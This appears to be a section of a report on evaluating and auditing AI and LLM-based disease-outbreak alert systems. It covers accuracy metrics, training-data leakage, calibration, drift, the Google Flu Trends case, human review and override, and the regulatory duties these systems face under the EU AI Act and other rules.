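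The trial also reported perfect accuracy. In *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, Challener and O'Horo (2026) object that the extracted fields, such as theme, time and place, included no quantitative data. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model would copy a case count correctly.

### How early web-based systems detect outbreaks

Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge (2022) provide the best historical benchmark in *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection*. They tested whether changes in the number of online reports revealed seasonal influenza epidemics in 24 countries between 2013 and 2019. The reports came from EIOS and HealthMap, which gathers news and official alerts. They used laboratory-confirmed cases as the reference standard.

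The report counts detected 175 of 238 epidemics (73.5%) at some point, but only 22 (9.2%) within two weeks before or after the start. The positive predictive value for individual countries ranged from 9% to 100% for HealthMap and from 0% to 100% for EIOS. The number of available reports and a country's level of development and location explained part of the variation.

This test used the number of articles and ignored their content. It was also a hard test, because influenza returns every year and newspapers have little reason to report its first week. An unfamiliar disease might make the news sooner. An LLM could improve on article counts by extracting when and where people fell ill, but not in a country where nobody published a report.

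More recent studies measure different things, so they don't show whether the 9.2% has improved. Paudyal and colleagues report that news-based signals came 13 to 14 days before official notifications of bird flu, but they counted from the date of the event, as extracted from the article. If birds died on 1 March, a newspaper reported it on 12 March and the official notice followed on 14 March, this method would give a lead of 13 days, but staff reading the newspaper would gain only two.

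The same study used news data to predict outbreaks, with an AUC of 0.63 for France and 0.70 for Germany at the national level, and 0.77 for German districts. These results are modest for a disease that European newspapers cover heavily.

### EpiGuard

*EpiGuard* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more autonomous system, built at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to issue warnings about more than 50 diseases. An LLM plans each task and uses other tools to collect data, assess the risk and write a report. The data are mainly official figures, such as the weekly case counts published by the American disease-control agency and the share of tests positive for respiratory pathogens published by the Chinese one. This makes EpiGuard less exposed to rumours than a system that reads news.

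When a region has enough past data, EpiGuard tries more than 30 forecasting models on the most recent weeks and uses the one with the smallest error. It then applies fixed rules:

| Risk level | Latest value | Or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | In the top 10% of past values | Above the highest past value |
| Warning | In the top 25% | In the top 10% of past values |
| Watch | In the top half | Rising |
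| OK | Below all these limits | Below all these limits and not rising |

These rules could produce many alerts. If new weeks resembled past ones, at least one in ten would be "Critical", so a region that monitored 50 diseases would get about five such alerts a week. The problem is worse for rare diseases. If a state had reported no measles in more than nine weeks out of ten, the lower limit of its top 10% would be zero, and under the published formula another week with no cases would count as "Critical".

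When past data are scarce or absent, as they would be for a new disease, the LLM itself sets the risk level from official information. Wei and colleagues report no accuracy results for these judgements. They also don't report the sensitivity, PPV or false-alarm rate of EpiGuard's warnings overall.

The tests of EpiGuard measured the accuracy of four-week forecasts for five Chinese and ten American data series. EpiGuard's errors were about 10% smaller than those of the next-best system on the Chinese data and 14% smaller on the American data. But on the Chinese data, Toto 2.0, one of the forecasting models in EpiGuard's pool, did slightly better on its own than the full system. The only evidence about warnings is a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, in which EpiGuard forecast a rise before the official notice.

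Wei and colleagues used earlier weeks for training and tuning, then tested the forecasts on the latest 20% of weeks. Some models may still have been trained on information about the test events, because EpiGuard's LLM and several of its forecasting models were pretrained on large collections of other data. The researchers don't compare the test dates with the end dates of those collections.

EpiGuard also saves its working methods for reuse when a report passes format and consistency checks. These checks don't test whether the warning later proved right, so EpiGuard could reuse methods that produced a false alarm.

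### Outbreaks the model has already read about

Developers can test a text-reading system by replaying reports from past outbreaks, but an LLM's training data may include how those outbreaks ended. Suppose a model trained in 2025 is given a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from December 2019. It may rate the risk as extreme because its training data describe the pandemic that followed. It may also rate a false rumour from the same month as low risk because the data include later articles that corrected it. Its sensitivity and PPV would then look better than they would on new reports.

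Splitting the test data by date doesn't prevent this form of the leakage described earlier, because the LLM's developers trained the model before the test began. The safest test uses events that happened after the model's training data end. Qwen 2.5 came out in September 2024, so such a test could use Paudyal and colleagues' articles from 2025 onwards.

New events will be scarce at first. If a model detects 36 of 40 older outbreaks and 6 of 10 new ones, its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, but the 95% confidence interval for the new ones is 26% to 88%. Evaluators can get more evidence by changing details in old reports. If they change a count from 15 to 19 and the model still extracts 15, it is probably recalling the original. WHO's outbreak reports need this check because they have been public since 1996 and models may have been trained on them. Evaluators should also turn off web search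 during a replay, or the system could retrieve later reports about the outbreak.

A silent trial avoids these problems if staff save each alert, its source text and the model version on the day the alert is issued. Staff could run such a trial when a new platform is introduced. ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) describes Epi+, a multilingual system for detecting and assessing health threats, which is due to start in nine European pilot countries in 2027.

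### What a stated confidence means

An LLM can attach a confidence, such as 90%, to each fact it extracts. It generates that number the same way as the rest of its text, so nothing guarantees that 90% of such answers will be right. Evaluators have to compare the stated confidences with checked answers, as they would for any other probability.

They should do this separately for each kind of fact. In the bird-flu study, 92% of the model's dates were right but only 73% of its locations. If a model gave 90% confidence to every answer, its confidence would be about right for dates but much too high for locations. Risk scores also need local checks, because Qwen's urgency ratings improved the prediction of outbreaks in Germany but did not consistently improve it in France.

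A model's confidence that it has read an article correctly differs from the probability that the reported event happened. For example, it may assign a 95% probability that an article reports ten cholera deaths, while only 40% of similar articles turn out to be true. The probability that the article reports the deaths and that they happened is then about 38%. Calibrating that estimate requires confirmed outcomes, because rereading the article can only show whether the model extracted the report correctly.

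### Confirming a report

Staff usually start confirming a report by tracing it to its original source. They look for the earliest version, check its date and place, and find out who supplied the information. If forty articles all depend on one radio interview, the agency has only one source, and asking another LLM to read the same articles would not add an independent one.

The next step is to ask the local or national health authority, as WHO's country office did in the cholera example. The authority may know of the patients and already have a diagnosis. If it has received no reports, staff need to ask whether anyone has looked, because a clinic without tests may have nothing to report. An agency that gets no answer should record the alert as unresolved. Counting it as false would make the system's PPV look too low and could train a later model to ignore places where officials rarely reply.

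If nobody knows the cause of an illness, the agency can request samples from patients, animals or water. Tracing an alert's source may take a few minutes, so it is worth doing for many more alerts than a sampling visit is.

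## Auditing a live alert system and assigning responsibility

An alert system can pass a silent trial and later get worse, even if nobody changes the model. The agency running it will notice only if it keeps the right records, and can respond quickly only if it has already decided who will act.

### What changes after launch

*Drift* is a change in the data or the hazard that makes a model's past performance a poor guide. It can start in several places:

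| Change | Example | Likely first sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A rain gauge fails, or a clinic stops sending data at weekends | Missing or repeated values |
| Reporting rules | A ministry widens the case definition of a disease | A jump in counts on the date of the change |
| Hazard | A new variant causes different symptoms | More confirmed events with low scores |
| Model version | A supplier updates the language model that reads news reports | Different scores for the same old cases |
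| Behaviour | News of an outbreak sends people with mild symptoms to the doctor | More alerts, of which staff confirm a smaller share |

PPV can fall because the model has got worse or because events have become rarer, as in the earlier beach example. Retraining the model would not help in the second case.

Staff can check for some faults with little effort by rescoring the same few hundred old cases every week. If the scores change, someone has altered the software or the way it processes data. If they don't, the software is probably working as before, but the hazard may still have changed.

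### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from searches how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. CDC already published that figure, but one to two weeks late. In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) compared 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and built a model from the 45 that matched best. The model's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with CDC's figures in weeks they had not used to fit it.

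Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the flu pandemic in spring 2009, and Google revised the model that autumn. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. During the 2012–13 season, one estimate was more than double the CDC's figure.

Lazer and colleagues also compared Flu Trends with a simple model that used CDC's own delayed figures and the time of year. The average error was 0.486 percentage points for Flu Trends and 0.311 for the simple model. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches contained useful information. Google could have improved the system considerably by correcting its estimates each time CDC published new figures.

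There are three main explanations for the errors:

- **News coverage.** Google said that heavy reporting of the 2012–13 flu season had led healthy people to search for flu, and it adjusted the model to dampen such surges. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but point out that the estimates had been too high for more than two years.
- **Changes to the search engine.** In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who typed symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could produce more flu searches without any more flu. Lazer and colleagues favour this explanation, but their evidence is mostly the timing. Google never published the 45 searches, so outsiders couldn't test it directly.
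- **Chance matches.** Google had compared 50 million searches with only 1,152 data points, so some would match by luck or because they also peaked in winter. Its engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball. A model that partly detected winter would miss a spring pandemic, but this doesn't explain as well why the later errors were nearly all in one direction.

Regular checks could have detected the problem without identifying its cause. An unbiased model should overestimate in about half of all weeks. If weekly errors were independent, the chance of eight overestimates in a row would be 1 in 256. Errors in flu estimates persist for weeks, so eight in a row would be weaker evidence of bias than if the errors were independent, but a run lasting most of a winter would clearly justify an investigation. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

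### An audit routine

An agency can build its audit around a few records and calculations:

1. **Save every score, including those below the threshold.** Each entry needs the time, place, model version, threshold and inputs as they stood at that moment. If staff save only the alerts, they can't later work out what a lower threshold would have caught.
2. **Record every human decision.** The entry should give the reviewer, the time and the reason, even when the decision is to do nothing. English staff left most decisions blank, so auditors can't tell which alarms a person had considered and dismissed.
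3. **Record why each test took place.** An alert, a routine visit, a complaint and a random audit all select different cases. The record also needs separate times for the sample and the result.
4. **Wait until enough results have arrived.** Staff should compare months at the same age, such as 90 days after each month ends.
5. **Compare the results with the model's probabilities,** first overall and then by region and group.

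When several models work in sequence, the log should include each model's output. Gu, Xu and Li describe a system in Shanghai in which one AI agent reads a patient's record within 30 seconds, and others then assess the risk, classify reports and help with the field investigation. If the final assessment is wrong, an auditor has to know whether the first agent misread the record or a later one misjudged it.

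Calculating the PPV before all alerts are resolved can distort it. Suppose a system raises 40 alerts in a month, and staff have so far confirmed ten and dismissed ten. The PPV is 25% if they count the other 20 as false and 50% if they leave them out. The final PPV could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. An audit in Germany might have to wait about 26 weeks for late outbreak reports.

To check calibration, staff can add up the probabilities of all the alerts they tested. The total is the number of real events they should have found. If the alerts are independent, this formula measures how far the actual number is from that total:

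*z* = (confirmed events − sum of *p*) / √(sum of *p*(1 − *p*))

Suppose staff tested 60 alerts, each with a stated probability of 30%. They should have found about 18 events. If they found nine, *z* is −9/√12.6, or about −2.5. A well-calibrated model would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time, so the stated probabilities are probably too high.

Comparing groups is harder because each group has fewer events. If a system detected 90 of 100 urban outbreaks and 7 of 10 rural ones, the difference could be due to chance. But the 95% interval for rural sensitivity runs from 35% to 93%, so the system could also be missing more than half of rural outbreaks. The agency can combine several years of results, and it needs some random audits in each group to find outbreaks the system missed.

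Researchers often omit this comparison. Altamirano, Vreeken and Ghebreab (2025), in *Machine Learning and Public Health*, reviewed 35 Dutch studies and found that most did not analyze subgroups. They screened only the most relevant results of two searches, so they may have missed better studies. An agency that buys a model will often have to make the first comparison itself.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

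After a serious miss, a system's managers may be tempted to call it a one-off. Written conditions make that harder. For a beach model, they might look like this:

| Condition | Response |
|---|---|
| No rain data for three hours | Show "no prediction" and rely on samples and staff reports |
| Far fewer confirmed events in a quarter than the probabilities imply | Check the inputs, then recalibrate |
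| Confirmed events increasingly have low scores | Retrain the model and test it on later data |
| A sewage spill at a beach that the model rated safe | Stop using the model to reopen beaches until staff find the cause |
| Performance falls below that of the manual method | Return to the manual method and run the model silently |
| The supplier releases a new version | Run both versions on live data before switching |

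The conditions for suspension can't be too sensitive. Suppose an agency runs a monthly check at 14 beaches, and each check has a 1% chance of a false warning. That makes 168 checks a year, and if the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false warning is about 82%. A single warning should therefore start an investigation, and suspension should require stronger evidence or a more serious failure.

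An agency deciding whether to suspend a model should compare it with whatever would replace it. A model that has lost half its sensitivity may still catch more contamination than testing one sample a week. The agency also has to keep the manual method available, because it can't return to testing overnight if it has dismissed its samplers and ended its laboratory contract. It should keep some staff in practice and count their cost as part of the model's cost.

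Retraining can make a model worse if the new data come only from cases it flagged. Retraining can also erase the evidence of a failure, so the agency needs to keep the old model and its scores.

### When acting on an alert hides the event

If a city closes a beach because of an alert and nobody falls ill, the closure may have prevented the illness or may have been unnecessary. With infectious diseases, the response can prevent the event itself. Suppose a hospital system raises 100 alerts, and 40 of them would lead to an outbreak if staff did nothing. Staff act on every alert and prevent 30 outbreaks. Only ten alerts are followed by one, so the PPV appears to be 10% instead of 40%. In general:

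apparent PPV = true PPV × (1 − share of events prevented)

An agency usually doesn't know what share of outbreaks it prevented, so it can't simply reverse the calculation. If its developers retrain the model on the recorded outcomes, the model will learn that the warning signs are mostly harmless and give lower scores to similar wards. Staff will then stop acting, and the outbreaks may return.

The best way to check an alert is to measure the hazard before the response can change it. Closing a beach keeps people out of the water but doesn't clean it, so a sample taken at the time of closure still shows whether the alert was right. On a ward, staff can take swabs on the day of the alert and have a laboratory check whether the patients already carry the same strain. The results show whether infection was spreading, but not how large the outbreak would have become.

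The timing of the response is useful too. If cases had already been falling for three days when staff acted, their action didn't start the decline.

Records of scores near the threshold can help measure the effect of a warning. If a city posts warnings at a score of 5%, beach-days that score 4.9% and 5.1% should have almost the same risk, but only the second group gets warnings. A sharp drop in reported illness just above the threshold would suggest that the warnings work. The comparison needs many beach-days and is of little use for estimating the effect of warnings at much higher scores. It also fails if officials overrule the model most often near the threshold without recording it.

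### Human review as a safeguard

People who review alerts can defer to the machine too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

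People also ignore automated warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings they saw. Many of those overrides may have been correct, since many of the warnings were unimportant. Reviewers learn to dismiss alerts when they see hundreds of false ones for every real one, and they learn to agree with a system that is usually right.

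Neither study concerned outbreaks, and there is little evidence about AI in surveillance offices. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review of AI for monitoring hospital infections. In that review, the models usually performed well, but few studies had examined workload, cost or the effect on patients.

An agency can measure how well its reviewers judge alerts. It can add old alerts with known outcomes to the daily list, including some convincing false ones, and ask reviewers to record their own view of some alerts before they see the model's score. It should also test a random sample of the alerts that reviewers dismiss.

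To disagree with a model sensibly, a reviewer needs more than its score. The screen should show:

- the readings or case counts behind the alert, and which data are late or missing
- how often similar alerts have proved real
- whether today's conditions are unlike those in the training data
- any action that staff have already taken.

At Takapuna, a note about the earlier rain would have answered the resident's main complaint.

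### Who may override an alert

Reviewers need the power to raise a warning when the model doesn't, as well as to cancel one. Safeswim's staff and England's analysts already have this power. Without it, human review can reduce false alarms but can't catch events the model misses.

Raising a warning and cancelling one don't need the same safeguards. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to let one duty officer raise a warning but require a second person, or a clean test result, to cancel it. The safeguards should also depend on how much harm the response could do, since closing a city's only water supply on one person's suspicion could itself be dangerous.

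The agency should record who made each override, when and why, and score cancelled and added warnings the same way it scores the model. An official under pressure from hotel owners might cancel a correct warning, and a nervous one might issue dozens of needless warnings. The agency should also name the people who can change the threshold and suspend the system, with deputies for nights and weekends. A supplier can advise on those decisions, but it has a financial interest in keeping the system running.

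### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its main duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list of high-risk uses, which doesn't name outbreak surveillance. Some related systems are on it, and others could qualify as medical devices:

| System | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Predicts sewage overflow that affects drinking water | High-risk, according to the European Commission's draft examples |
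| Sorts patients in emergency care | High-risk |
| Assesses the health risk posed by people entering an EU country | High-risk |
| Predicts bacteria at a bathing beach | Probably not high-risk, since the list covers water supply |
| Finds unusual rises in clinic counts or news reports | Probably not high-risk |
| Reads a patient's scan report to suggest a diagnosis | High-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it |

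A new version of Eva, the Greek border-testing system, would probably fall under the third row because Eva used its ratings to decide which people to test. Its designers could object that it rated types of traveller instead of individuals.

The sewage example comes from the AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission page. The page's examples are hard to apply to alerts. It treats software that detects anomalies in electricity-grid data to support critical decisions as high-risk, but not software that detects anomalies for a human operator to check. Much of its reasoning depends on whether a warning is essential to safety or only one precaution among several, so a water company with no other way to detect an overflow would have a weak case for calling its model low-risk.

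Adding a human reviewer doesn't change an AI system's classification, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) notes that the guidelines are non-binding and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

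The high-risk duties are binding but don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July:

| Date | Duties that apply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk uses on the Annex III list |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

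A system already in service when the AI Act's duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities can't rely on that exemption after August 2030. An agency that redesigns its model because of drift could therefore face the duties sooner. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by then.

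The duties will cover much of the audit routine described above once they apply. Under Articles 12 and 26 of the Act, high-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and organisations using them must keep the logs for at least six months. That is too short for many alert systems. In Germany, for example, staff could delete the scores just as the last outbreak reports arrived. Article 14 requires that human overseers be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, stop the system, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend a system if it has reason to think using the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

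An agency that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts another system to a high-risk use, takes on the legal duties of a provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the original supplier must then share documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the agency technical access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one, so an agency should check the contract before adapting a general tool.

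The amendment also makes it easier to audit for bias. In exceptional cases, organisations that use AI may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias and other data won't do. They must protect the data and delete them afterwards. The amendment explicitly does not require organisations to do such an audit.

### Other binding rules

The International Health Regulations require the countries that are party to them to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours and to notify WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an event may be an international emergency. A machine's alert doesn't start the 24-hour period by itself, because the duty to notify follows a human assessment. But an agency that leaves a serious alert unread for a week may find it hard to explain the delay in assessing it.

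China's legislature revised the country's infectious-disease law in April 2025. Gu, Xu and Li report that the revision wrote monitoring and early warning into law. A 2024 guideline from nine government departments calls for collecting data through many channels and building a network to monitor groups of symptoms. Hospitals have widely followed its approach, although it is policy guidance and not a statute. In Tianjin, 284 medical institutions have joined the network, which covers 42 notifiable diseases and five groups of symptoms.

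China's disease-control agency says it will next improve the system's sensitivity and accuracy in detecting new diseases and unexplained clusters. Showing that sensitivity has improved would require testing patients the system did not flag.

### Official advice and calls for standards

CDC's guidance on evaluating surveillance is advisory. Its *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (2001) lists nine qualities for evaluators to assess, including sensitivity, PPV, timeliness, data quality and stability. A 2004 framework for early outbreak detection adds a timeline from first exposure to the public-health response, which helps evaluators find where delays occur. Both are still useful for auditing a machine-learning system, but they predate current methods, so an agency has to add checks on calibration and model versions.

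WHO's advice on AI is newer but less specific. *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) sets out six principles, including transparency, accountability and equity. Altamirano and colleagues describe WHO's ethics guidance as high-level and lacking practical tools for reporting bias. WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) is closer to an audit plan. It recommends documenting a system throughout its life and considering closer monitoring after launch when the risk is high.

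*Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports on a 2026 commentary by physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten. They argue that public-health agencies are adopting AI haphazardly and without adequate vetting, and call for stronger governance and for validating each tool in every population it will serve. Their commentary covers chatbots and health apps as well as surveillance, so a single standard would have to address very different risks.

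Training in AI also lags behind its use. CIDRAP's *Adoption of artificial intelligence outpaces training in field epidemiology programs* reports a 2026 survey of 105 field epidemiologists in Canadian, European and American training programmes. The survey found that 66% used AI at work, but only about one in five had received training in it. Most users wanted help with code, and 91% used AI to fix coding errors. The results therefore don't show how well these epidemiologists would judge a machine's alert, but respondents asked for instruction on using AI to detect outbreaks.

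The AI Act's training duty already applies, including to systems that aren't high-risk, but the 2026 amendment weakened it. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level. An agency that relies on reviewers to catch a model's mistakes will have to set its own standard, for example by testing reviewers on past alerts before they can cancel a live one.
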